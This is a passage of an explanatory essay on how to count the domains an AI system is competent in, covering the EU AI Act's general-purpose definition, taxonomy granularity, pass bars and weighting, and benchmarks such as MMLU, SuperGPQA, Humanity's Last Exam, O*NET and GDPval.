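# Counting how many domains an AI system is competent in: how to divide the domains and how to weight them

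## What does it mean to count the domains an AI system is competent in?

Counting domains is one way to measure how general an AI system is. An evaluator lists areas, such as school subjects or work tasks, tests the system in each, and counts those in which it does well enough. A chess program scores at most one, and only if the list includes games. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, score far higher on most lists. People who call chess programs narrow and language models general usually have an informal count like this in mind.

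Once a law depends on how many domains a system is competent in, the method of counting them has to be written down. The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model". According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, these providers must keep technical documentation, record what the model can and cannot do, disclose a summary of the training data and have a copyright strategy. The definition requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", which excludes a model that only spots faulty components on a production line. But it doesn't specify what makes tasks distinct, so translating a letter from French and translating one from Polish could be two tasks or one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose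 AI models* (2025) reject a precise list of tasks as "not feasible" and rely mainly on the amount of computation used in training.

In a footnote to *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) remark that the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. A handful of tasks may be a wide range if each task is a whole domain of ability, but the number has to be much larger if each is one specific type of problem. They note that either reading can produce the same verdict, as long as "wide range" is defined to match. That is correct, but most of the difficulty in counting is in settling that definition.

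A measure of breadth would be useful even without the Act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a highly specialised system may do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble in many sectors at once. A general system can spread a problem from one use to the next and be used in settings nobody anticipated. A regulator who knows how broad a system is can better judge whether rules for a single sector are enough.

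### The terms and the formula

A domain is one entry on a list of areas of competence, such as a school subject, a work task or a mental ability. A taxonomy is the list together with the rule for dividing it. Many taxonomies have levels, as when a library puts optics under physics and physics under science. Granularity is how finely a taxonomy divides a given range of competence. The pass bar is the score a system must reach in a domain for that domain to count. A domain's weight is how much it contributes to the total relative to other domains.

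The breadth count is then the number of domains in which the system reaches the pass bar, and the breadth share is that number divided by the number of domains on the list. With weights included, the general formula is

B = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where n is the number of domains, wᵢ is the weight of domain i, and pᵢ is 1 if the system's score in domain i reaches the bar and 0 if it does not. When every weight is 1, B is the plain breadth count.

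Take an invented language model, a list of four domains and a bar of 70 points out of 100.

| Domain | Score | Reaches 70? | Weight | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 74 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Medicine | 68 | no | 1 | 0 |
| Programming | 91 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Translation | 83 | yes | 1 | 1 |

B is 3, so the breadth share is 3/4, or 75 per cent. Medicine is two points below the threshold and counts the same as a score of zero. Programming is 21 points above it but still counts as only one domain.

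### Four choices inside every count

The 3 depends on someone's choice of domains, how finely to divide them, where to set the bar and how to weight them, and a different choice on any of these can change the result for the same model. If plumbing and surgery replace contract law and translation, B falls to 1. If translation is divided into four languages and the model passes three, B rises to 5. If the bar is lowered to 65, B rises to 4. If an evaluator gives medicine a weight of 3 because medical mistakes do more harm, B stays at 3, but the maximum score rises to 6, so B's share of the maximum drops from 75 to 50 per cent.

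Published lists differ on whether to include physical skills. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. One of the five is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a system without a body can score four out of five at best. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review Marcus's list in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* and conclude that physical skill adds to a system's generality but isn't required for AGI. They do require the ability to learn new skills. Burden and colleagues began with fourteen mental abilities and kept four. Moving about in the physical world was among those they dropped, though they conceded that a different selection might be defensible.

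Biologists have disagreed about granularity for much longer. Charles Darwin, who was tabulating which species had recorded varieties, wrote to J. D. Hooker on 1 August 1857 that "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers". Lumpers recognise fewer groups than splitters do, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project, and Darwin took the difference between them as evidence of how hard it is to tell species apart. Biologists still disagree about how many groups to recognise. A 2016 classification of the world's ferns has 319 genera, while a rival one from 2018 has 207.

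Most counts leave out weights, which gives every entry the same weight. That is also a choice, and it makes a domain's total weight depend on how finely the domain is divided. If translation is one of four entries, splitting it into four raises its share of the list from a quarter to four sevenths.

The discussion below focuses on the list of domains, its granularity and the weights. It covers the pass bar only where those three depend on it, because setting the bar is largely a matter of test design. The bar can still have a large effect. Burden and colleagues computed average ability scores over their four domains for fifteen language models, on a scale where a model's ability is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Eight models averaged above 3.5, four above 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 above 4.5. All fifteen date from early 2025 or before, and a bar that separates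 them well may not work for later models, so Burden and colleagues want policymakers to reset it periodically.

Setting the bar at "human level" is of limited help because people's abilities vary. Burden and colleagues imagine two tests on which people average 50 per cent. Everyone scores 50 per cent on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A model that reaches three quarters of the human average scores 37.5 per cent, which is worse than every person on the first test but better than more than a third of them on the second. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by using percentiles, and they compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill. On a test of English writing, for example, they compare it with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the bar fairer within each domain, but it also means that the reference group changes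 from one domain to another.

### Breadth, depth and autonomy

Breadth is easy to confuse with depth, which is how well a system performs at a given task. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, has great depth but almost no breadth. Morris and colleagues estimate that it performs above the level of the world's top scientists at this task.

The two properties are separate, but the pass bar connects them because a system's breadth depends on where the bar is set. A 2023 table by Morris and colleagues shows this. It lists that year's chatbots as general systems at the lowest performance level, "Emerging", which means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. At the next level, "Competent", which means equal to the median skilled adult, it lists the same technology as narrow, because language models reached that level only on a subset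 of tasks, such as short essays and simple code. A breadth count is therefore incomplete unless it states the bar.

Autonomy, the other property, is how far a system acts without outside direction. It depends partly on how people choose to deploy the system. Morris and colleagues give it a scale of its own with six levels, from no AI at all, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, up to a fully autonomous agent, and they stress that designers may settle for a lower level than the technology allows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate actual systems on both properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and the ratings come apart:

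| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 2 |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |

A self-driving car can get through traffic without a human driver, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write code, but it did nothing until someone typed a request. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey, sorts the qualities that make a system an agent under five headings, which include autonomy but not breadth.

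The difference between breadth and autonomy matters to anyone who counts domains out of concern about risk. A high count is not evidence that a system acts on its own, and a system competent only in driving can drive a car through a city without human help.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

The AI Act requires a yes-or-no classification, since a company either has the duties or does not. Morris and colleagues also divide breadth into two categories. Their grid has six rows for performance, including one for "No AI", and two columns for generality, "Narrow" for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks and "General" for a wide range of non-physical tasks. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in the set, what proportion a system must master, and whether any are compulsory. They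 expect the proportion to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people fail at many tasks and still count as generally intelligent, and they hesitate to name a figure such as 90.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the grid but adds a third column, "Broad", between the other two. A definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and calls for a "multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", with separate entries for topics, tasks, languages and so on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the scheme of Morris and colleagues, credits the scheme with treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, though that description fits the scheme's rows better than its columns.

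Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the most explicit scale of degrees, which runs from 0 to 5. A system at level 0 cannot do any task in any domain. A system at level 1 masters one specific task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. At level 2 it masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games in general. At level 3 it works across domains that require different cognitive capabilities, at level 4 across most human cognitive domains, and at level 5 across all of them.

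The scale is a clear improvement on two columns, but it still needs a list of domains. "The majority of human cognitive domains" means more than half of them, and nobody can compute that share without knowing how many there are. At lower levels, the score depends on how finely the domains are divided. Waymo's car gets a 2 because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving and navigation as one domain containing several tasks. Someone who divides domains more finely could count recognising obstacles, planning a route and obeying traffic law as three domains, on the grounds that they draw on different capabilities, and argue for a 3.

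A cut-off can still turn a graded measure into a yes-or-no one. This requires an aggregation rule, which combines results on the parts into one result. Burden and colleagues try several on their four domains. One counts a model as general-purpose if it passes at least three. A stricter one requires all four, which they think would exclude some models that most people would regard as general-purpose.

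### Three families of lists

Most lists in use divide competence by academic subject, occupational task or mental ability. The best-known list of subjects comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Many lists of occupational tasks draw on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the work they involve. Lists of mental abilities come from psychology, where the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with one general factor at the top, ten broad abilities beneath it and more than seventy narrow ones at the bottom.

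The same piece of work can be classified differently depending on the list of domains. When a language model drafts a letter explaining a diagnosis to a patient, the work counts as medicine on a list of academic subjects, as one of a physician's many tasks on a list of occupations, and as partly verbal expression and partly reasoning on a list of mental abilities.

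## What does passing a list of academic subjects show?

Academic subjects are the easiest domains to count because schools, universities and licensing boards have already written the exams. MMLU combines 57 such exams into one test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that they built it because language models were quickly matching or beating people on existing tests. Models beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language exercises released in 2018, within a year. They matched people on its harder successor about a year later, although they were still well below people at understanding language as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the tests covered too little, because models learned from all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, and hardly any test covered the specialised subjects in that text. A test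 with many subjects would also help to find a model's blind spots.

### Where the 57 subjects came from

Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools. Every question has four options, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) traces the sources for each subject, and some are narrow. Most of the college biology questions come from one GRE practice test, so a system that passes college biology has done well on roughly one practice exam.

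The choice of 57 subjects is not based on a theory of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that 57 is also the number of Atari games in a well-known test of game-playing programs. They put a subject under "Other" if it fit nowhere else or had too few freely available questions. Their paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the released version has 14,042, according to the subject-by-subject table in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024).

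OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9 per cent, with 69 per cent in US foreign policy and 26 per cent in college chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues credit it with "unusual breadth", but it did not reach expert level, which they put at about 90 per cent, in any subject. It would therefore pass 0 of the 57 subjects if the pass mark were expert level, and most of them if the pass mark were just above guessing.

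The list mixes subjects with levels of schooling. Twenty-five of the 57 names contain a level, such as "high school" or "professional". Mathematics has separate entries for elementary school, high school and college, plus abstract algebra and high school statistics. Medicine is spread over college medicine, professional medicine, clinical knowledge, anatomy, medical genetics and several more. But professional law is one entry that covers torts, contracts, property, evidence and criminal law. A system that is good only at mathematics can therefore score five, while one that is good only at American legal practice scores one. Merging the entries that differ only in level would cut the list from 57 to 49.

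Keeping the levels of a subject separate has some merit. GPT-3 scored higher on college mathematics (35.0 per cent) than on elementary mathematics (29.9 per cent), the reverse of what a teacher would expect from a pupil, and a single mathematics entry would have hidden this. *GreekMMLU* (2026) handles this more neatly by listing 45 subjects and recording the level of education separately, so an evaluator can examine results by subject or by level without inflating the number of subjects.

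### Other lists, other boundaries

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, merged MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 categories, partly to "reduce redundancy". They also removed 5,886 questions that most of eight small models could answer, added harder ones from other sources, and raised the number of options from four to ten for most questions. This changed the balance of the test. Engineering makes up 8 per cent of MMLU-Pro but only about 1 per cent of MMLU, where the only engineering subject is electrical engineering. One of the 14 categories, with 924 questions, is "other", which can hardly count as a domain of competence.

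A second regrouping also has 14 categories, but different ones. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare how consistently models answer in different languages, because MMLU's own four broad groups were too coarse for that. The regrouping has no category for engineering, so electrical engineering shares a miscellaneous group with world religions and public relations. The paper lists formal logic under both mathematics and logic, but its totals count those questions only once. MMLU itself puts formal logic in the humanities.

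*SuperGPQA* (2025) divides subjects much more finely, sorting 26,529 graduate-level questions into 13 disciplines, 72 fields and 285 subfields. *SuperGPQA* criticizes existing tests for neglecting areas such as agriculture, light industry and service work. Contract law is a separate subfield, and mathematics has 20 subfields. Psychology has two entries and 1,157 questions in MMLU, but in *SuperGPQA* it is a single subfield under education, with 87 questions.

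For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked experts around the world for 2,500 very hard questions and let them choose or declare the subject of each. The subject list therefore grew from the questions, and it covers over 100 subjects very unevenly. Mathematics makes up 45 per cent of the 2,158 questions that need no image, according to *ReThinker* (2026). Phan and colleagues wanted this emphasis because they think difficult mathematics tests reasoning that is useful in many fields.

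| Test | Entries on its list | Questions | Largest group | Its share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 14,042 | Professional law | 11% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 | 12,032 | Mathematics | 11% |
| *SuperGPQA* | 13, 72 or 285 | 26,529 | Science (one of the 13) | 37% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | over 100 | 2,158 | Mathematics | 45% |

Lists also vary by country. *KMMLU* (2024), a Korean test, draws mainly on licensing exams and includes gas technology and aircraft maintenance. *ArabicMMLU* (2024) includes Islamic studies at three levels of school and a driving test. Each list is a reasonable record of what some group tests, but there is no reason to treat any of them as the correct division of knowledge.

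### The weights hidden in question counts

An overall score on MMLU can be an average over subjects or an average over questions. If sᵢ is the score in subject i, nᵢ is the number of questions in it and N is the number of questions in the whole test, the two are

subject average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₅₇) / 57

question average = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n₅₇s₅₇) / N

In the question average, each subject's weight is its share of the questions, nᵢ/N. Hendrycks and colleagues report averages weighted this way. Professional law has 1,534 questions, and moral scenarios, which asks whether everyday actions are wrong, has 895. Ten subjects, including college chemistry, computer security and medical genetics, have exactly 100 each, so professional law outweighs all ten combined. Law most likely has so many questions because the students collected what they could find for free, and American bar exam practice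 questions are plentiful.

Suppose system A scores 50 per cent in professional law and moral scenarios and 90 per cent in the other 55 subjects. Averaged over subjects, its score is (2 × 50 + 55 × 90) / 57, or 88.6 per cent. The two weak subjects contain 2,429 of the 14,042 questions, so its score averaged over questions is (2,429 × 50 + 11,613 × 90) / 14,042, or 83.1 per cent. Suppose system B scores 50 per cent in the ten smallest subjects and 90 per cent in the other 47.

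| | Subject average | Question average | Breadth count at a bar of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 88.6 | 83.1 | 55 |
| System B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 47 |

B has the higher question average, although it fails ten subjects and A fails two. Someone who read only that average, which is the figure usually reported, would think B was more capable and perhaps broader.

The same thing happens to real models. *SuperGPQA* reports each model's score four ways, giving equal weight to every question, every subfield, every field or every discipline:

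| Model | Questions equal | Subfields equal | Fields equal | Disciplines equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high), from OpenAI | 55.22 | 54.94 | 52.11 | 48.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic | 48.16 | 51.38 | 51.23 | 53.15 |

OpenAI's model leads Anthropic's by seven points in the first column and trails it by nearly five in the last. OpenAI's model scored 62 per cent in science and 37 per cent in history, while Anthropic's scored 45 and 54 per cent. Science has 9,838 questions and sociology has 143, so when all disciplines count equally, one sociology question weighs as much as about 69 science questions. The top model also changes, from DeepSeek-R1 when scored by question to DeepSeek-R1-Zero when scored by discipline.

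A breadth count avoids this problem because it ignores how many questions a subject has. Scores in small subjects are still less reliable, though, because chance affects them more. A system that would answer 75 per cent of all possible college chemistry questions correctly will score below 70 per cent on a sample of 100 about one time in ten. With the 1,534 questions in professional law, a system with the same ability would almost never score that low.

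### Paquin and Jain on the two halves of MMLU

A plain average has another weakness, which Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out. It treats a question that nearly every model gets right like one that separates strong models from weak ones. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates these properties of the questions together with the abilities of those who answer them. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

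P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied this method to 1,000 AI models with freely downloadable weights, which gave them about 14 million answers. They used MMLU's own grouping to divide the test into 19 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), with 3,153 questions, and 38 other subjects, with 10,889. They then treated each AI model as having two abilities, one for each part, and estimated the correlation between them at 0.965. A statistical model with two abilities also predicted held-back answers better than one with a single ability.

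Paquin and Jain conclude that the two parts do not measure a single interchangeable ability. Their estimate excludes a perfect correlation, but at 0.965 it is very close to one. The two abilities share about 93 per cent of their variance, and for five models in six the standardised abilities differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The clearest exceptions are models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which is much stronger in STEM than its other results would suggest. The choice of models probably raises the correlation, because they range from 3.2 million parameters to over 180 billion, and in such a mixed group the large models tend to beat the small ones at everything.

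Their finding about selection is more useful in practice. Suppose a company wants a model for scientific work and shortlists the 50 with the best MMLU totals. That list leaves out 11 of the 50 models that are best at STEM, or 22 per cent. It leaves out only 8 per cent of the models that are best at the other subjects, which make up 78 per cent of the questions.

Paquin and Jain warn against reading the 22 per cent as proof that STEM is a separate kind of competence. Random sets of questions as small as the STEM part displaced 14.4 per cent of the top 50, and sets made up of whole subjects displaced 22.4 per cent, slightly more than STEM did. So a total score is a poor guide to any block of subjects of that size, however the subjects are grouped. When Paquin and Jain removed duplicate models from the sample, the displacement for STEM rose to 28.8 per cent.

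They also claim, more boldly, that the MMLU total mainly measures the retrieval of facts and gives too little weight to reasoning. They tested this by relating each question's difficulty to nine features of its wording. Questions with many names, such as those of people and places, were harder in STEM but not in other subjects, and this was the only one of the nine contrasts to survive their strictest correction. They also found that as STEM questions required longer chains of reasoning, stronger models' scores fell slightly more than weaker models' scores, though most of the apparent effect came from the marks that weak models earn by guessing. These results are weak support for such a broad claim. The test also equates STEM with reasoning and other subjects with recall, which they themselves call imperfect. College biology requires a lot of memory, and formal logic, which is classed as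 non-STEM, is almost entirely inference.

### What subject lists are good for

Tests based on subject lists are quick and easy to run because a computer can mark multiple-choice answers. Wang and colleagues needed only 20 to 30 minutes to run a model with 7 billion parameters through MMLU-Pro. These tests also make comparison easy, so Paquin and Jain could compare 1,000 models on identical questions.

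A system specialised for one task would also struggle to pass a long list of subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to specialise a small model in professional law. It scored 32.8 per cent after training on about 2,000 extra practice questions, and 36.1 per cent after further training on 1.6 million summaries of court cases, which is not far above guessing. Even if the training had worked, the model would have gained only one subject out of 57, and a chess program or AlphaFold would gain none. A high score in nearly every subject is therefore good evidence that a system is not narrow in the way those programs are.

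### What a pass leaves open

The evidence is weaker on what the system can do in each subject. Much of MMLU tests recall of text. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, against 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. MMLU scores also typically varied by 4 to 5 points across 24 reasonable wordings of the instructions, enough to move a subject across the pass bar.

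Models may also have seen the questions before. Hendrycks and colleagues found no sign that the models of 2020 had memorised their questions, but the test has been public ever since. *SuperGPQA* reports that some websites with practice exercises publish wrong solutions, and that leading models often repeated both the wrong answer and the faulty steps behind it. A model that had worked the problem out would be unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Some newer tests therefore keep some questions private, including *GreekMMLU*, which withholds 4,948 of its 21,805.

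Wrong answer keys, by contrast, lower the scores of systems that know the subject. When experts checked the MMLU questions that Wang and colleagues had kept, they found 350 with wrong answers and 385 that were unusable for other reasons. Paquin and Jain cite an error rate of 6.49 per cent for the whole test. The errors are unevenly spread, and in virology reviewers found the marked answer wrong in 33 per cent of the questions they checked. A system that knew virology perfectly would score about 67 per cent on such a set and miss a pass mark of 70, so the count of competent domains would be one too low.

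The largest gap is between passing an exam and doing the work. Some of the Korean licences behind *KMMLU* are open only to people with at least nine years of experience in the industry, so those licences certify experience as well as exam performance. A model that passes has only answered the questions. Similarly, a system that correctly answers all 1,214 multiple-choice questions in the *ArabicMMLU* driving test may be unable to steer a car, while a self-driving car that cannot read the questions would fail. Text-only lists leave out physical skill and most practical work that has no single correct answer, such as calming a patient or negotiating a contract.

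### After the scores reach the ceiling

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU as increasingly too easy for the best models. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in March 2023, and by January 2025 the best models were above 90, according to Phan and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that experts would score 89.8 per cent. Because MMLU itself has an error rate above 6 per cent, the best models have little left to gain except by reproducing the mistakes in its answer key.

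Harder tests separate the models again, but they don't necessarily measure breadth better. Phan and colleagues tried each question for Humanity's Last Exam on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. A model with a low history score on that exam has failed questions chosen because earlier models failed them, and it may still know more history than most historians. Published scores also go out of date quickly. *ReThinker* reports about 25 per cent for Grok 4, a 2025 model, which doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

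MMLU can still serve as a minimum requirement. A system that fails a third of the subjects is missing something that many other systems have, and the evaluator can see from the failed subjects where to look. The evaluator needs the score in every subject, because a system can have a high average and know nothing about one of them. A model that guesses at random in virology and averages 91.2 per cent in the other 56 subjects still has a subject average of 90 per cent.

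## What does a list of occupations and work tasks show?

Many evaluators start from a list of jobs rather than exam subjects, because passing an exam doesn't prove that a system can do the work. Most use O\*NET, which lists the tasks in each occupation and includes survey answers about how often workers perform each task and how important it is.

### From a journal entry to a job family

O\*NET sorts the same work in two ways, by job and by activity. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that version 30.2 contains 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task, spread over 923 occupations. That is about 20 tasks per occupation. Some studies count 1,016 occupations, which includes titles without task data, such as the catch-all "Surgeons, All Other". O\*NET groups its occupations into 23 job families.

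*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind MMLU-Pro) uses one of the tasks, preparing adjusting journal entries, as an example. Accountants do this at the end of a period so that the books show income and costs in the right month or year. The list puts the task under accountants, who are in the business and financial operations family.

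On the activity side, O\*NET links the task to a detailed work activity, then to a broader intermediate one, and then to one of 41 general work activities. The journal entry fits best under "processing information", which belongs to one of nine groups, information and data processing. That group falls under mental processes, one of four top-level categories. The others are information input, interacting with others, and work output.

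Counting occupations and counting activities can give very different results. A system that can do everything an accountant does, and nothing else, is competent in 1 of 923 occupations. But accountants gather information, analyse it, explain it to clients and check it against rules, so the same system could be competent in perhaps a dozen of the 41 activities.

When Mouchel and colleagues matched O\*NET's tasks with data on AI use, only about 2 per cent of the task descriptions appeared in more than one occupation. Nurses and engineers both write reports, but O\*NET words the task differently for each, so a system that writes well gets credit for the same skill many times.

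To count occupations, the evaluator also has to decide how many of an occupation's 20 or so tasks a system must master. A system that can do 18 of an accountant's 20 tasks passes if the rule requires a majority but fails if it requires all of them. The firm still needs an accountant if the other two tasks are advising a worried client and taking responsibility for the accounts.

### GDPval's 44 occupations

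OpenAI used O\*NET to build GDPval, a test of whether AI models can produce the things that professionals produce at work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. From each sector, it selected up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance, required no physical work. OpenAI's model GPT-4o classified the tasks as digital or not.

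This produced 44 occupations whose workers together earn about 3 trillion dollars a year. The full list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges, but no teachers. Some of the choices are side effects of the method. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, so private detectives count as a retail occupation and customer service representatives as a finance occupation. Concierges probably made the list because they were compared only with other occupations in real estate.

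Each occupation has 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn notes and screenshots into a printed procedure for handling reservations. Half of the tasks take an expert four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours.

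OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. They cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 general activities (63 per cent) but only 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks (14 per cent). The 1,470 are presumably all the O\*NET tasks for the 44 occupations. The percentages differ because Patwardhan and colleagues measured the coverage of the same 220 tasks at two levels of O\*NET.

### How well the best models do

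Experts from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) reported an updated figure of roughly 74 per cent for the top model in a conference poster, also called *GDPval*.

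A breadth count needs the number of occupations in which the model reaches parity, and an overall figure of 74 per cent doesn't give that number. In 2025 results varied widely by occupation, and in some occupations every model did badly. Five public tasks per occupation are also too few for a reliable verdict. If a model would match professionals on 60 per cent of all the tasks in an occupation, it would match them on two or fewer of five random tasks about 32 per cent of the time, and the evaluator would wrongly record a failure.

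There is less direct evidence for the newest models. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the 220 public tasks. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was 6 points ahead on the company's overall index. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point gap means that judges would prefer the newer model's work about 44 times in 100. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so the newer model may have scored lower simply because it did less work on each task.

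These ratings can't be used for a breadth count either, because they compare models with one another. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the scale by giving one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. A model rated 1700 usually beats that one, but its work may still not be good enough for a law firm to accept.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, used a passing threshold much closer to an employer's. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from its own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

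That result is compatible with the 74 per cent, because GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions and all the necessary files, which makes them easier than a job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was wanted and where to find the information. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. A model that passes "lawyers" on GDPval can therefore draft legal documents to a clear brief, which is a large part of a lawyer's work but not all of it.

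The score also doesn't measure how serious failures are. Other experts examined the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and rated about 3 per cent of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. An occupation would still count as passed if a model won most comparisons but occasionally did something dangerous.

### The same tests on two lists

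Wang and colleagues examined what tests other than GDPval cover. They collected 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, for AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in several steps, for example in a web browser. From the larger benchmarks, they drew tasks in small batches until further batches added almost nothing new, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then assigned each task to entries on two lists drawn from O\*NET, one of job families and one of activities. Human annotators agreed with its choices about 90 per cent of the time.

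Together the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5 per cent) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4 per cent). The list of activities is longer but easier to cover, because a typical task belongs to only a few job families and can involve many activities. For example, someone who reconciles a company's invoices is working in finance, but the task involves getting information, analysing data and coordinating with colleagues.

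The contrast is sharpest for narrow benchmarks. SWT-Bench, which consists of software testing tasks, covers one job family (4.3 per cent of the job list) but eight activities (19.5 per cent of the activity list). A system that could only test software might therefore get credit for about a fifth of all general work activities, so the activity list may be a poor way to distinguish narrow systems from general ones.

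The figure is also high because many activities apply to both digital and physical work. Watching a server log and watching a furnace both count as monitoring, so a benchmark with no physical tasks can still cover that activity.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that only 24 activities had any benchmark. That is 11 fewer than Wang and colleagues covered, even though Hudson used ten times as many benchmarks. The 17 activities without a benchmark are physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching, and resolving conflicts.

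Part of the explanation is that the collections differ. Wang and colleagues included two benchmarks of physical work and two of social interaction. They also seem to have matched tasks to activities more generously. Even for GDPval's 220 public tasks, where the material is identical, Wang and colleagues' figure corresponds to 24 activities, while Patwardhan and colleagues counted 26. A reproducible count therefore needs both a published list of domains and a rule for deciding which domain a piece of work belongs to.

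Coverage here measures what the tests include. A single task is enough to cover a job family, even if every AI system fails it, so the 85.4 per cent is an upper limit on the breadth these benchmarks could show in a system.

Most of the evidence also comes from one corner of the economy. Wang and colleagues found the benchmark tasks overwhelmingly concentrated in the computer and mathematical job family, which has 7.6 per cent of US employment. Other families do most of their work on computers too, yet hardly appear:

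| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the emphasis on code to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to state and a computer can check the answers. They grant that skill in software helps with work in many other fields, which is a fair defence of the emphasis if the aim is to build useful agents, but a weaker one if the aim is to measure breadth. Most of the tasks they analysed outside computing, business and office work took six steps or fewer, so a system could pass in those other fields without attempting a long assignment.

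### Exposure and competence

Research on AI and jobs often reports "exposure", which is easily mistaken for competence. A task is exposed if access to an AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues produced the dominant benchmark by having GPT-4 rate O\*NET's tasks. Mouchel and colleagues rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs again with seven freely downloadable models. They gave each model news and research passages about the task, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to identify the step that takes the most time. One version of their index also weights the models to fit data on what people use Claude for.

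A task scores 1 if a general AI system is enough to halve the time, and 0 if AI cannot halve it. If halving the time would require additional software, deeper integration with a company's systems, or the ability to interpret images, the task scores δ, a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The exposure of an occupation is then

E = t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₙsₙ
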